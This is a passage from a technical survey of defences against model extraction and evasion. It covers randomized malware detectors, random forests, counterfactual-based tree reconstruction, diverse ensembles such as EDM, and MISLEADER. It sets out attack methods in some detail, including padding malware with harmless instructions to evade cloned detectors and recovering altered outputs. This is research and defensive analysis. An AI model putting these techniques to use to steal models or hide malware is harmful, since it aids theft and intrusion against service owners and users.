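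Khasawneh and colleagues collected 3,000 malicious and 554 ordinary Windows programs and gave the attacker a fifth of them, about 700. The attacker ran these programs on a machine with a similar detector, recorded the detector's decisions and trained clones on them. The researchers measured the clones' fidelity on another fifth of the programs.

Single detectors were easy to copy. Neural-network clones disagreed with logistic-regression detectors less than 1% of the time for every feature set, and matched neural-network detectors slightly less well. The attacker didn't need to know which features the detector used or how many instructions it observed before each decision, because they could try several possibilities and keep the one that gave the highest agreement. Using the clone, they then inserted harmless instructions into malware. Adding one instruction to each short block of code hid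 most of the malware from logistic-regression detectors and slowed it by about 10%.

The defence, called RHMD (resilient hardware malware detector), switches at random between detectors with different feature sets. It isn't strictly a random subspace ensemble, because its designers chose the sets deliberately, but it hides information in the same way. Khasawneh and colleagues tested pools of two and three detectors, then a pool of six that used each of three feature sets with two observation periods. Clones agreed with RHMD less often as the pool grew, even when the attacker trained them on all the feature sets together. Malware altered using these clones no longer escaped detection.

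Some of this drop in agreement was unavoidable, because no clone can predict which detector the service will pick at random. So the agreement rate alone doesn't measure how much the attacker failed to learn.

Random switching is particularly useful in a detector that checks a program repeatedly. If altered malware fools two of three detectors and the service picks one at random for each of ten checks, the malware has less than a 2% chance of passing all ten. But a harmless program that one of the three wrongly flags also has less than a 2% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

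Adding three detectors to an open-source processor increased its area by only 1.72% and its power consumption by only 0.78%. *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) instead proposes using a single detector and introducing random errors into its calculations by changing the processor's voltage. The paper reports that this needs less storage, power and circuitry than an RHMD with two detectors, which is the least resource-intensive version of RHMD and also the least secure. *Silent Blindness* (2026) examines hardware faults in malware detectors, a threat that doesn't depend on copying them.

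### The bound and its price

Khasawneh and colleagues support their design with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to get close to the right answer with high probability. They argue that a learner can copy even a very complex classifier if its answers are fixed, but that switching randomly between detectors introduces an error that depends on how often the detectors disagree.

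The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let s(x) be the probability that the service calls program x malware. The best clone with fixed answers always gives the service's more frequent answer, so any such clone's total disagreement with the service is at least the average, over all programs, of

min(s(x), 1 − s(x)).

With two equally likely detectors that disagree on a share Δ of programs, the attacker's minimum error is Δ/2. Vorobeychik and Li's formula gives the same value for a perfect copy of either detector. With three equally likely detectors, the minimum error is one third of the share of programs on which they do not all agree, and the attacker reaches it by copying their majority vote.

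This limit holds for any number of queries, so random switching does cap fidelity to the service's actual answers. But the service's error rate limits how tight the cap can be, because a clone that always gave the true answer would disagree with the service exactly when the service was wrong. If the owner wants every possible clone to disagree with the service on at least 20% of programs, the service must be wrong on at least 20% of them.

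Suppose a service answers each query with one of three detectors, chosen at random, and each detector is wrong on 6% of programs. If they all make the same mistakes, a perfect clone of one matches the service everywhere. If no two are wrong on the same program, they disagree on 18% of programs, and every clone must differ from the service at least 6% of the time. But at least two detectors are then right about every program, so a majority vote would make no mistakes. An attacker who learns the service's most frequent answers therefore gets a clone that is always right, while honest users get a service that is wrong 6% of the time.

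Switching randomly between classifiers hides little if they usually agree, and causes errors for honest users if they don't. Khasawneh and colleagues report that RHMD's accuracy without evasion equals the average of its detectors' accuracies, so users lose the difference between the best detector and the average one. The spam filter that switched between two classifiers was wrong on 3.8% of unaltered emails, so the two can have disagreed on at most 7.6% of them. A perfect copy of either classifier would disagree with the service on no more than 3.8%.

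According to *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018), Vorobeychik and Li's analysis similarly implies that the owner should either choose uniformly among the classifiers or always use the most accurate one, depending on how much robustness matters relative to accuracy.

Drawing features at random doesn't guarantee much disagreement either. Yang and Chen trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on a spam data set with 57 features. A random forest considers a random subset of features at each split, yet nine features appeared in at least 80% of the trees and 22 in at least half. Yang and Chen therefore propose giving less weight to features that are likely to change a tree's answer when altered, and using a random selection of trees for each query.

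In their example with three small trees, a spammer has to change one feature to fool a single tree and two to win a majority vote. If the filter uses a selected pair of trees and requires both to classify the email as harmless, the spammer has to change three features. The stricter rule accounts for part of this gain, and it would also block more legitimate emails.

### Random committees in RESSAP

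*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with random selection. The method, RESSAP, starts with an existing classifier and scores each feature for importance and robustness. Importance is how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled, and robustness is how little accuracy changes when small random noise is added. RESSAP then trains new classifiers on the highest-ranked features, with noise added to the training data. It answers each query by adding up the probabilities from a random third of these classifiers.

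Choosing three classifiers from ten gives 120 possible committees, but the classifiers' feature sets overlap heavily. Each set contains the top features ranked by importance, robustness, or the sum of the two, and the sets range in size from one feature to all of them. Within a ranking, each larger set therefore contains all the smaller ones. This overlap should help accuracy, but it limits how much the committees can disagree.

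Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested RESSAP on 600 artificial inputs with ten features. Their attacker used multi-line search, an evasion method by Nelson and colleagues that looks for the boundary by bisection along several directions.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Successful evasion attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
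| RESSAP without added training noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| RESSAP without random committees | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |

Random committees reduced the attacker's success rate by only about three percentage points. Most of the protection remained without them, so it must have come from how the method trains and combines its classifiers. The random committees had a larger effect on the number of queries needed for evasion. Evading full RESSAP took more queries than evading the original classifier for 78.08% of inputs, compared with 65.50% when the committee was fixed. These percentages don't show how many more queries the attacker needed.

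None of these tests measures extraction, because the attacker never trains a clone whose answers could be compared with the service's. The attacker also doesn't adapt to random committees, for example by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they haven't compared RESSAP with other robust designs. A test of extraction could use the same models and train clones on equal numbers of answers from the fixed and random versions.

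## Voting ensembles and random forests

Bagged ensembles and random forests, which consist of many decision trees, are random only during training. Once trained, their members vote, and the same query always gets the same answer. So if such an ensemble resists extraction, it must be because its decision boundary is hard to copy.

Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2016 that ensembles such as random forests may be more resilient to extraction because attackers would obtain only "relatively coarse approximations" of them. They said they had not tested any ensembles, and readers have to infer the reasons for the conjecture from how they attacked single trees.

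### Path-finding on a single tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of the input space. Its confidence score depends on the training examples that reached it, so different leaves usually have different scores. The path-finding attack by Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together to identify the leaf.

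In their example, the features are size, from 0 to 100, and colour. The attacker sends a red object of size 50 and receives the identifier of leaf 2. Sizes 0 and 100 give other identifiers, so the attacker bisects and finds that the identifier changes at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries the other colours and finds that only red leads to leaf 2, so that leaf must cover red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. Every new identifier gives the attacker another leaf to explore, and the attack ends when no unexplored leaves remain.

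Tramèr and colleagues tested their extraction attack on eight public decision trees from BigML. The attack exactly copied every tree in which each leaf had a unique identifier, using between 5,966 queries for a tree with 49 leaves and 101,057 for one with 318. BigML also answered queries with missing features, which let the attacker work down from the top of the tree and reduced these figures to 1,788 and 29,609.

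### What voting hides

Consider a forest of three small trees with two features between 0 and 1:

| Tree | Answers "positive" if |
|---|---|
| A | x₁ > 0.1 and x₂ > 0.7 |
| B | x₁ > 0.25 and x₂ > 0.4 |
| C | x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ > 0.2 |

Each tree has three leaves, so it divides the input space into three regions. Together, the trees' six thresholds form a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 cells, and inputs can reach ten combinations of leaves. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features, because sᵢ thresholds on each feature i give (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… cells. With nine thresholds on each of ten features, there are ten billion cells, even though the trees may contain only 90 splits.

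The vote also removes the identifiers that path-finding needs. Suppose the attacker fixes x₂ at 0.8 and raises x₁ from 0 to 1. Tree A switches to "positive" at 0.1, B at 0.25 and C at 0.6, but the majority changes only at 0.25. If the service shows the share of votes, the attacker sees all three changes but can't tell which tree caused each one. If two trees switch in opposite directions at the same threshold, the share doesn't change.

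Shared identifiers can hinder extraction even with a single tree. One BigML tree, about how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 different identifiers. Without incomplete queries, path-finding visited only a fraction of the leaves, and the clone agreed with the target on 86.4% of inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space.

Known guarantees for label-only access are much weaker too. With yes-or-no features, path-finding needs on the order of m·d queries for a tree with m leaves and d features. The best label-only method that Tramèr and colleagues knew of needs a number of queries that grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. A forest rewritten as one tree can be as deep as all its members combined, so ten trees of depth five could require a tree of depth 50, for which that power is 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

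These arguments assume that the service returns only the vote. According to a 2019 comparison by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Google and Microsoft returned the leaf for random forests as well as for single trees. If a service returns the leaf reached in every member tree, an attacker can run path-finding on each tree separately, without exploring the grid.

### Why an approximate copy may be easy

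The large number of cells makes the forest look more complicated than it is. The three trees above vote "positive" if x₁ > 0.25 and x₂ > 0.7, or if x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ > 0.4. A single tree with five leaves can express this rule exactly. The thresholds x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2 never affect the majority, so an attacker who wants to copy the service's answers doesn't need to find them.

Owners of ensembles often replace them with a single model, because running many models for every query is slow. The owner runs the ensemble on a large set of inputs and trains a smaller model to reproduce its outputs. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described this method in *Model Compression* (2006), and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed it further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). An attacker can do the same by paying for the ensemble's answers. Successful compression shows that a smaller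 model can approximate an ensemble well. It doesn't prove that an attacker who sees only labels will need few queries, because the owner has suitable data and full access to the members' scores, which the attacker may lack.

A copy with a few errors may be all the attacker needs. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a study of attacks on decision trees, notes that a copy that only has to match the target's accuracy is easier to make than a faithful one, because it doesn't have to reproduce the target's mistakes. Many of a forest's small regions may contain no realistic inputs, and errors there don't matter to an attacker who resells predictions.

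### Learning trees and forests from labels

Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted a method called importance-weighted active learning to extract trees and forests with label-only access. The attacker labels a small random sample using the service, trains a first clone, and then goes through a stream of new inputs. For each input, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Change the clone so that it gives the input a different label, choosing the change that causes the fewest errors on the answers collected so far.
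2. Calculate how much this change raises the clone's error rate. A small increase means that the earlier answers leave the label in doubt.
3. Query the input if the increase is below a threshold. Otherwise, query it only with some probability p, which is lower for larger increases.
4. Give each answer a weight of 1/p when calculating later error rates.

The weights correct for the inputs the attacker skipped. If the attacker queries only one in ten inputs of a certain kind, each answer has to count ten times.

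The threshold after n inputs is √(c₀ ln n/(n − 1)) + c₀ ln n/(n − 1), where c₀ is a constant that the attacker can adjust. The method's original experiments on trees used c₀ = 8, which gives a threshold of 0.29 after 1,000 inputs and 0.03 after 100,000. This setting is very cautious for a tree with many small leaves. Relabelling a leaf that contains 1% of the inputs can raise the error rate by at most 0.01, so the attacker would query every input in that leaf until the stream reached about 1.1 million inputs.

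Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the method with path-finding on single trees:

| Data set | Queries, path-finding | Queries, active learning | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of clone from active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris flowers | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |

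On the Adult data, active learning needed 13 times as many queries, which would cost about $24 at a hundredth of a cent each, but it did not use leaf identifiers or incomplete queries. Hiding the leaf identifiers thus made extraction more expensive but did not prevent the attacker from getting an equally accurate model.

The table doesn't show how often the clones agreed with their targets. For the steak survey, the clone was 21 percentage points more accurate than the target, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test inputs. The clone was therefore a poor copy, despite its higher accuracy. On the Adult data, similar accuracies are compatible with anything from 1% to almost 39% disagreement.

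To extend the method to forests, the attacker trains a forest as the clone and changes its vote by changing some of its trees. If 60 of 100 trees vote "positive", 11 have to switch to give "negative" a majority. There are more than 300 billion ways to choose 11 trees from 60, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest trying random selections and keeping the one that causes the fewest errors. The attack needs only the target's final label, so it doesn't matter that voting hides the leaves. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test it on forests, and their query counts apply only to single trees. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that only a few studies have examined query-based extraction even of single decision trees.

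### Exact copies through counterfactual explanations

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extracted random forests directly, using a service that explains its decisions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an input close to the customer's own that would have received a different answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $2,000 higher. Each counterfactual gives the attacker a point on the decision boundary that they would otherwise have to find by bisection.

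The Tree Reconstruction Attack assumes that the service always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen box. For the three-tree forest above, the attack starts at the centre of the input space, (0.5, 0.5), which the forest classifies as "negative". The nearest "positive" input is just past x₁ = 0.6, so the attacker splits the space there and repeats the procedure in each of the two boxes. The centre of the right-hand box is "positive", and the nearest "negative" input gives the threshold x₂ = 0.4. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label and the attacker does not split it further. The attacker recovers the five-leaf tree after nine counterfactual requests, of which four find a threshold and five confirm that a box has only one label.

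Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on forests trained on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending by criminal defendants. The clones were exact for every size of forest:

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Adding trees did little to hinder extraction. Across the forests tested, the number of queries needed grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power of 0.38, so a forest with ten times as many nodes took about 2.4 times as many queries. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the trees, which allows a much smaller tree to reproduce a large forest exactly.

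COMPAS is an easy case, though, because it has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, which leaves little room for a complicated boundary. In the worst case, the attack needs 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… − 1 queries, or about 20 billion for ten features with nine thresholds each. Khouna and colleagues also attacked single trees on data sets with up to 43 features. The attack usually needed far fewer queries than path-finding, but its advantage was smaller for large trees on the data sets with the most features. They did not test forests on those data sets.

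The attack also gets far more information than a service that returns only labels would give. An attacker with labels alone can find a threshold by bisection but can't be certain that a box contains no further boundary. If a differently labelled region takes up a millionth of the box, 100,000 random queries will miss it about 90% of the time. The counterfactual service rules out such regions with a single answer. Real services may refuse to search inside arbitrary boxes, although they have reason to allow some restrictions because, for example, a loan applicant can't become younger.

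An attacker who will accept an inexact copy doesn't need the boxes. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained a clone on the service's answers and counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues ran this attack and a later refinement against the same COMPAS forests. With 3,000 queries, the clones agreed with their targets on 98% to 100% of the test inputs, whatever the number of trees. Knowing that the target was a forest helped the attacker, but knowing its exact settings made little difference.

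For services that provide counterfactuals, these results contradict the conjecture of Tramèr and colleagues, at least on this small data set. They don't show how well an attacker could copy a forest from labels alone.

There is less evidence on gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the service adds up their outputs. Khouna and colleagues' theory covers boosted trees, but their experiments do not. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, lists an attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac on boosted trees and neural networks trained on security data. In that attack, counterfactuals gave better clones than predictions alone. The reconstruction attack should work the same way on boosted trees, since their final label also changes only at the trees' thresholds.

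### An ensemble with a secret code

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) presents an ensemble with a security proof. Each member learns a different random split of the classes into two groups, such as cats, ships and frogs against dogs, trucks and birds. With M members, each class has a secret M-bit codeword that records its group in each member. The service assigns an image to the class whose codeword is closest to the members' answers. If that codeword differs from the answers in a fraction r or more of its bits, the service declines to answer.

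The proof concerns evasion. The attacker knows the training data and the training method but not the codewords, and must alter a given image so that the service misclassifies it. The defence also succeeds if the service declines to answer.

The codewords of two classes differ in about half of the M places, so the attacker has to flip about M/2 answers to make a cat pass for a dog. Suppose the alteration fails on a share δ of those members. About Mδ/2 answers then still don't match the dog's codeword, and the service declines to answer if this number is at least Mr. For r < δ/2, the chance of success is at most

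exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With 1,000 members, δ = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this is 0.7%. The owner can't make r arbitrarily small, because members also make mistakes on ordinary images and the service would decline to classify too many of these images.

The result depends on an unproven assumption that no small alteration fools nearly all random groupings. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 40 random classifiers. It held for most pairs of classes, but many images could be altered so that the classifiers mistook them for frogs. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs are so distinctive that a network learns to recognise them separately, whatever other classes are in their group.

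The proof also holds only if the attacker chooses all queries before seeing any answers. Its reasoning is that removing one member would almost never change an answer, so the answers reveal almost nothing about any member's grouping. But the calculation treats all patterns of members' answers as equally likely, whereas the patterns for typical cat images cluster around the codeword for cats. An attacker who submits images that the service only just accepts may therefore learn more than the proof allows.

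Shi and colleagues tested ten rounds of adaptive queries only by experiment. The attacker trained a small neural network on the service's answers and used it to create altered images, which the ensemble resisted well when r was small. Shi and colleagues did not report how often the attacker's network agreed with the ensemble, so the attack may have failed because the network was a poor copy or because alterations that fooled a good copy didn't fool the ensemble.

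The security proof doesn't cover extraction because the attacker can copy the predictions without learning the codewords. In the paper's setting, the training data and method are public, so anyone can draw new random codewords and train a similar ensemble without querying the service. If both ensembles label 90% of ordinary images correctly, they agree on at least 80%. An attacker without the training data could send the service their own images and train an ordinary classifier on the labels it returns.

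## Ensembles trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

An attacker trying to copy an image classifier often has none of its training images. In Georgia Tech's *New Model Defense Strategy Prevents Cloning* (2021), Moinuddin Qureshi points out that attackers can instead send out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs of other subjects. This works because a network trained to recognise animals also responds systematically to photographs of furniture, and a clone that learns to respond in the same way learns much of the original task.

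Honest customers mostly send the kind of input the model is meant for, so the owner might be able to make the answers to unfamiliar inputs useless with little harm to those customers. Other ways of switching between classifiers trade accuracy for protection. An ensemble whose members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones would avoid this trade-off, provided that attackers and customers send different inputs.

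### The diversity loss

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) describes how to train such an ensemble of deep neural networks (DNNs), called an Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM). Training penalises each member for giving the correct class a low probability on labelled images for the task. It also penalises the members for giving similar answers on unlabelled images of other things.

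To measure similarity, they treat each member's class probabilities as a vector and take the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It is 1 if the members give identical answers and 0 if no class gets a positive probability from both. The quantity they want to reduce is the largest cosine among all pairs of members. But only the most similar pair affects that maximum, which makes it awkward to optimise, so they use a smooth substitute:

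DivLoss = ln Σ exp(cos(yₐ, y_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b.

The total loss is the average classification loss plus λ times DivLoss, where λ sets the weight of disagreement.

Suppose three members classify an unfamiliar image into three classes. A answers (0.9, 0.1, 0), B answers (0.1, 0.9, 0) and C answers (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A and C are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, and the loss is 1.65. If training changes C's answer to (0, 0.1, 0.9), the largest cosine drops to 0.22 and the loss to 1.22. The lowest possible value is ln 3, or 1.10. (Kariyappa and colleagues put the minimum at zero, which is true only for two members, but the constant makes no difference to training.)

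The number of classes limits how much the members can disagree. In a two-class service, at most two members can have outputs with a cosine similarity of zero, because a third must share a class with at least one of them. EDM is therefore better suited to services with many classes.

### Why repeating a query reveals nothing

For each query, the server uses a secret hash to select one ensemble member and returns that member's answer unchanged. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel could select another member, so an attacker could average the answers to near-copies of an image, as they can with repeatable label flips.

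Kariyappa and colleagues instead use a small neural network trained on a secret ten-class problem, such as recognising house numbers. The server doubles the number of the network's most probable class, from 0 to 9, and adds 1 if that class has a probability of at least 0.55. In an ensemble of five, the remainder when this hash is divided by five determines which member answers. If the most probable class is 3, with probability 0.8, the hash is 7, the remainder is 2 and the third member answers. If the probability is only 0.5, the hash is 6, the remainder is 1 and the second member answers.

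The same image always goes to the same member, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query, and slightly rotated or brightened copies usually go to that member too. But two different photographs of a living room may go to different members, and a flower classifier may then name two unrelated species. A clone trained on many such answers has to fit five conflicting sets of labels, with no record of which member produced each label. For a photograph of a tulip, all five members should answer "tulip", so the choice of member makes no difference to an honest user.

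### Results in the original tests

Kariyappa and colleagues tested EDM with five members on five image datasets. Their main attack, KnockoffNets, sends the target images from another dataset and trains a clone on the class probabilities it returns. The attacker could make up to 50,000 queries, which would cost $5 at Amazon's price, and used the same type of network as the target. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary ensemble trained without the diversity loss.

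| Target's data | Attacker's images | Target accuracy, single network | Target accuracy, EDM | Clone accuracy, single network | Clone accuracy, ordinary ensemble | Clone accuracy, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Clothing | 99.49% | 99.50% | 90.18% | 88.04% | 51.34% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Digits | 91.02% | 91.01% | 34.76% | 30.11% | 15.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.83% | 94.35% | 85.39% | 84.25% | 68.50% |
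| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.87% | 74.83% | 53.04% | 50.44% | 41.16% |
| Flowers-17 | Rooms | 95.15% | 95.22% | 69.85% | 54.78% | 30.15% |

The target lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy in every case, while the clone lost between 12 and 40 points. The largest drop, 39.7 points, was on Flowers-17, which has only 1,360 images, so that figure comes from a small test set. On every dataset except Flowers-17, ordinary ensembles reduced clone accuracy by less than five points, so most of the protection came from the diversity loss.

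These tests measured the clones' accuracy, which also puts bounds on their fidelity, because on the same test images the two can differ by no more than the target's error rate. EDM was wrong on 5.65% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the clone agreed with it on 63% to 74% of them. That is a substantial loss for the attacker, but Georgia Tech's claim that EDM makes a high-accuracy clone "almost impossible" is overstated.

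EDM also worked when the service returned only labels, because its members disagree about the most likely class as well as the probabilities. In this setting, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 54.98% accuracy, compared with 73.64% without the defence.

EDM did much less against Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), an attack that starts with a few images from the target's own distribution and alters them. On FashionMNIST, the clone reached 72.34% with EDM and 73.28% without it. Kariyappa and colleagues explain that altered versions of familiar images may not make the members disagree much.

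### Tests by other researchers

In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) repeated the KnockoffNets attack with larger networks. They also changed the attack images for two of the four targets, sending handwritten letters to the digit classifier and handwritten characters to the clothing classifier.

| Target's data | Clone accuracy from scores, undefended | Clone accuracy from scores, EDM | Clone accuracy from labels, undefended | Clone accuracy from labels, EDM |
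|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.39% | 98.90% | 98.84% | 97.44% |
| FashionMNIST | 71.58% | 21.42% | 57.95% | 15.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.55% | 72.30% | 69.60% | 62.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.89% | 43.78% | 27.44% | 20.52% |

The clothing classifier was better protected than any classifier in the original paper, with a drop of 50 points. For the digits, a gap of 39 points shrank to half a point. The most likely reason is that letters are made of the same kinds of strokes as digits, so members that agree about digits also tend to agree about letters. The networks also differed, so the change of images may not explain the whole difference. But an attacker can choose images that resemble the target's task, and nothing suggests that letters are harder to obtain than pictures of clothing.

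In Guo and colleagues' JBDA test, the MNIST clone was more accurate with EDM (79.34%) than without it (73.00%). Kariyappa and colleagues report that the hash adds about 2.5% to the computation on CIFAR-10, since only one member has to answer. Guo and colleagues found that EDM is slower than this suggests, because Kariyappa and colleagues' published code runs all the members when a batch of queries arrives.

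*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested EDM against seven attacks that need no real images from the target's distribution. In most of them, a second network generates the queries and learns from the service's answers which images to produce next. On CIFAR-10, EDM lowered clone accuracy by only three to seven points. The most successful attack still produced a clone with 89.32% accuracy, compared with 94.02% without a defence.

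These attackers fit the premise, since they have no data like the target's. Using invented images may have helped them, because EDM's members learn to disagree about natural photographs and may not do so about invented images. The attackers' 20 million queries may also have helped. That is 400 times as many as in the original tests, and would cost $2,000. Yang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Like Guo and colleagues, they were presenting a rival defence, so neither team was a neutral judge of EDM.

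### Averaging over altered copies

Kariyappa and colleagues themselves tested an attacker who tries to get around the hash. For each image, this attacker sends five copies with large random rotations, shifts and colour changes, hoping that different members will answer them, and uses the average of the five answers as the training label. The attack needs five times as many queries, so it costs up to $25 instead of $5.

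| Target's data | Undefended | EDM, ordinary attack | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.76% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

Averaging recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the flowers dataset, and about half on MNIST. Kariyappa and colleagues stress that the clones were still less accurate than those made from an undefended network. However, an attacker can skip averaging on targets where it lowers the clone's accuracy. If the attacker uses the better of the two methods for each target, EDM lowers the clone's accuracy by 2 to 19 points, rather than 12 to 40.

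Using five altered copies of each image, all made the same way, is also a modest attempt at an attack. Most copies still went to the same ensemble member as the original image, and large changes to an image can alter that member's own answer. An attacker could instead filter the answers, as in the test by Sethi and colleagues, and keep only the images whose altered copies all get the same label.

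An attacker could also build a clone with the same structure as EDM, with five networks and a sixth that chooses between them. Kariyappa and colleagues tried larger clones, but each was a single network. These performed about as well as the original clones on four targets and much worse on the flowers. A single network had to fit contradictory answers that a clone with its own selector could separate.

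### MISLEADER

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, later questioned whether owners can count on attackers to send unfamiliar inputs. They argue that large models now learn from so much public data that attackers may well have similar data. Their defence therefore trains replacement networks to serve customers well but teach a clone as little as possible, without trying to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

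Let f\* be the original model, d its replacement and f̂ a clone that the owner trains to simulate an attacker. P stands for ordinary images and P′ for the same images after random cropping, flipping, distortion and colour changes. With a loss L that is large when two outputs differ, the objective is

min over d, max over f̂ of  E_P[L(f\*(x), d(x))] − λ · E_P′[L(f̂(x), d(x))].

The first term keeps the replacement's answers close to the original's on ordinary images. In practice, Cheng and colleagues also train the replacement on the correct labels. The second term has a minus sign, so the simulated clone maximises the expression by matching d as closely as possible. In each round of training, the owner first trains the clone for a few steps to match d's answers on the altered images. The owner then adjusts d so that the clone fits those answers less well, while keeping d's answers close to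 the original's on ordinary images.

The service returns the average of the class probabilities from three such networks of different types (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121). The same input always gets the same answer, because there is no secret selection among the networks. Cheng and colleagues mix the types because, when they defended single networks, clones were most accurate if they had the same architecture as the target, and no single network matches the architecture of all three members. An attacker who knew the types were mixed could train a mixed ensemble as the clone, but Cheng and colleagues tested only single networks as clones.

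They ran two attacks that invent their own images. DFME uses the service's class probabilities, while DFMS-HL uses only labels. The results below are for ResNet-18 clones:

| Attack | Target's data | Clone accuracy, undefended | Clone accuracy, best rival defence | Clone accuracy, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 87.36% | 46.57% | 40.70% |
| DFME | CIFAR-100 | 58.72% | 18.03% | 15.28% |
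| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-10 | 84.67% | 73.93% | 71.04% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-100 | 72.57% | 52.98% | 55.82% |

On MNIST, the DFME clone reached only 11.81% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits. MISLEADER also raised the service's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46%, as one might expect from averaging several networks. Cheng and colleagues measured this accuracy on unaltered test images, but customers also send oddly cropped or discoloured photographs. These resemble the images on which the networks are trained to give answers that are hard to imitate, so the effect on customers may be less favourable.

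The table also shows that an attacker can avoid much of the protection by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the most likely class. Against MISLEADER on CIFAR-10, this label-only attack produced a clone with 71.04% accuracy using 8 million queries. The attack that used the probabilities reached only 40.70% with 20 million queries, which reflects a poor choice of attack.

MISLEADER also includes a theorem about attackers who invent their images. Under smoothness assumptions, the clone's error on honest inputs differs from its error on invented ones by at most a constant times the distance between the two kinds of input. This is only an upper limit, so a large distance allows the clone to do badly on honest inputs but does not guarantee it. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless take the theorem as support for their design, because they expect a larger distance to make the clone generalise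 less well.

Cheng and colleagues also compare MISLEADER with EDM under KnockoffNets. On CIFAR-10, they report clone accuracies of 54.85% against MISLEADER and 68.50% against EDM. Their figures for EDM and the undefended network exactly match those of Kariyappa and colleagues on all three data sets, so the EDM figures don't count as a new test, and the two defences may have faced somewhat different attacks.

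### Undoing the defence

Some defences alter answers using a rule that the attacker can reverse. Yang and colleagues add the same number to every class probability of a suspicious query, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. With ten classes and an added 0.5, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.233 and a probability of zero becomes 0.083. When this step was tested alone on CIFAR-10, clone accuracy fell by 19 to 35 points, depending on the attack.

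But these attackers did nothing to correct the answers. They could have recovered the original probabilities just by multiplying each one by six and subtracting 0.5. If they didn't know the added number, they could have estimated it from the smallest probabilities, which would hardly ever fall below 0.083.

*D-DAE: Defense-Penetrating Model Extraction Attacks*, a 2023 paper that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, deals with attackers who try to get past defences. EDM should be harder to undo than a fixed change to the probabilities, because on unfamiliar inputs there is no correct answer to recover. A photograph of a living room has no true flower species, and each member of the ensemble gives its own wrong answer. The attacker would have to work out which member replied, or reconstruct the average.

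MISLEADER may be more exposed. An attacker could train a practice model, apply the published defence to it, and compare its answers before and after. If the differences followed a pattern, the attacker could train another network to remove them from the real service's answers. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### What a few realistic images are worth

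In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence against an attacker who has a small number of images from the target's own distribution. The defence judges accounts rather than single queries, storing the features that the target computes for each account's latest 16 or 32 images. It groups these features by predicted class and compares each group with the features of that class's training images. With a single feature, the score for a class would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the weighted total of the class scores exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

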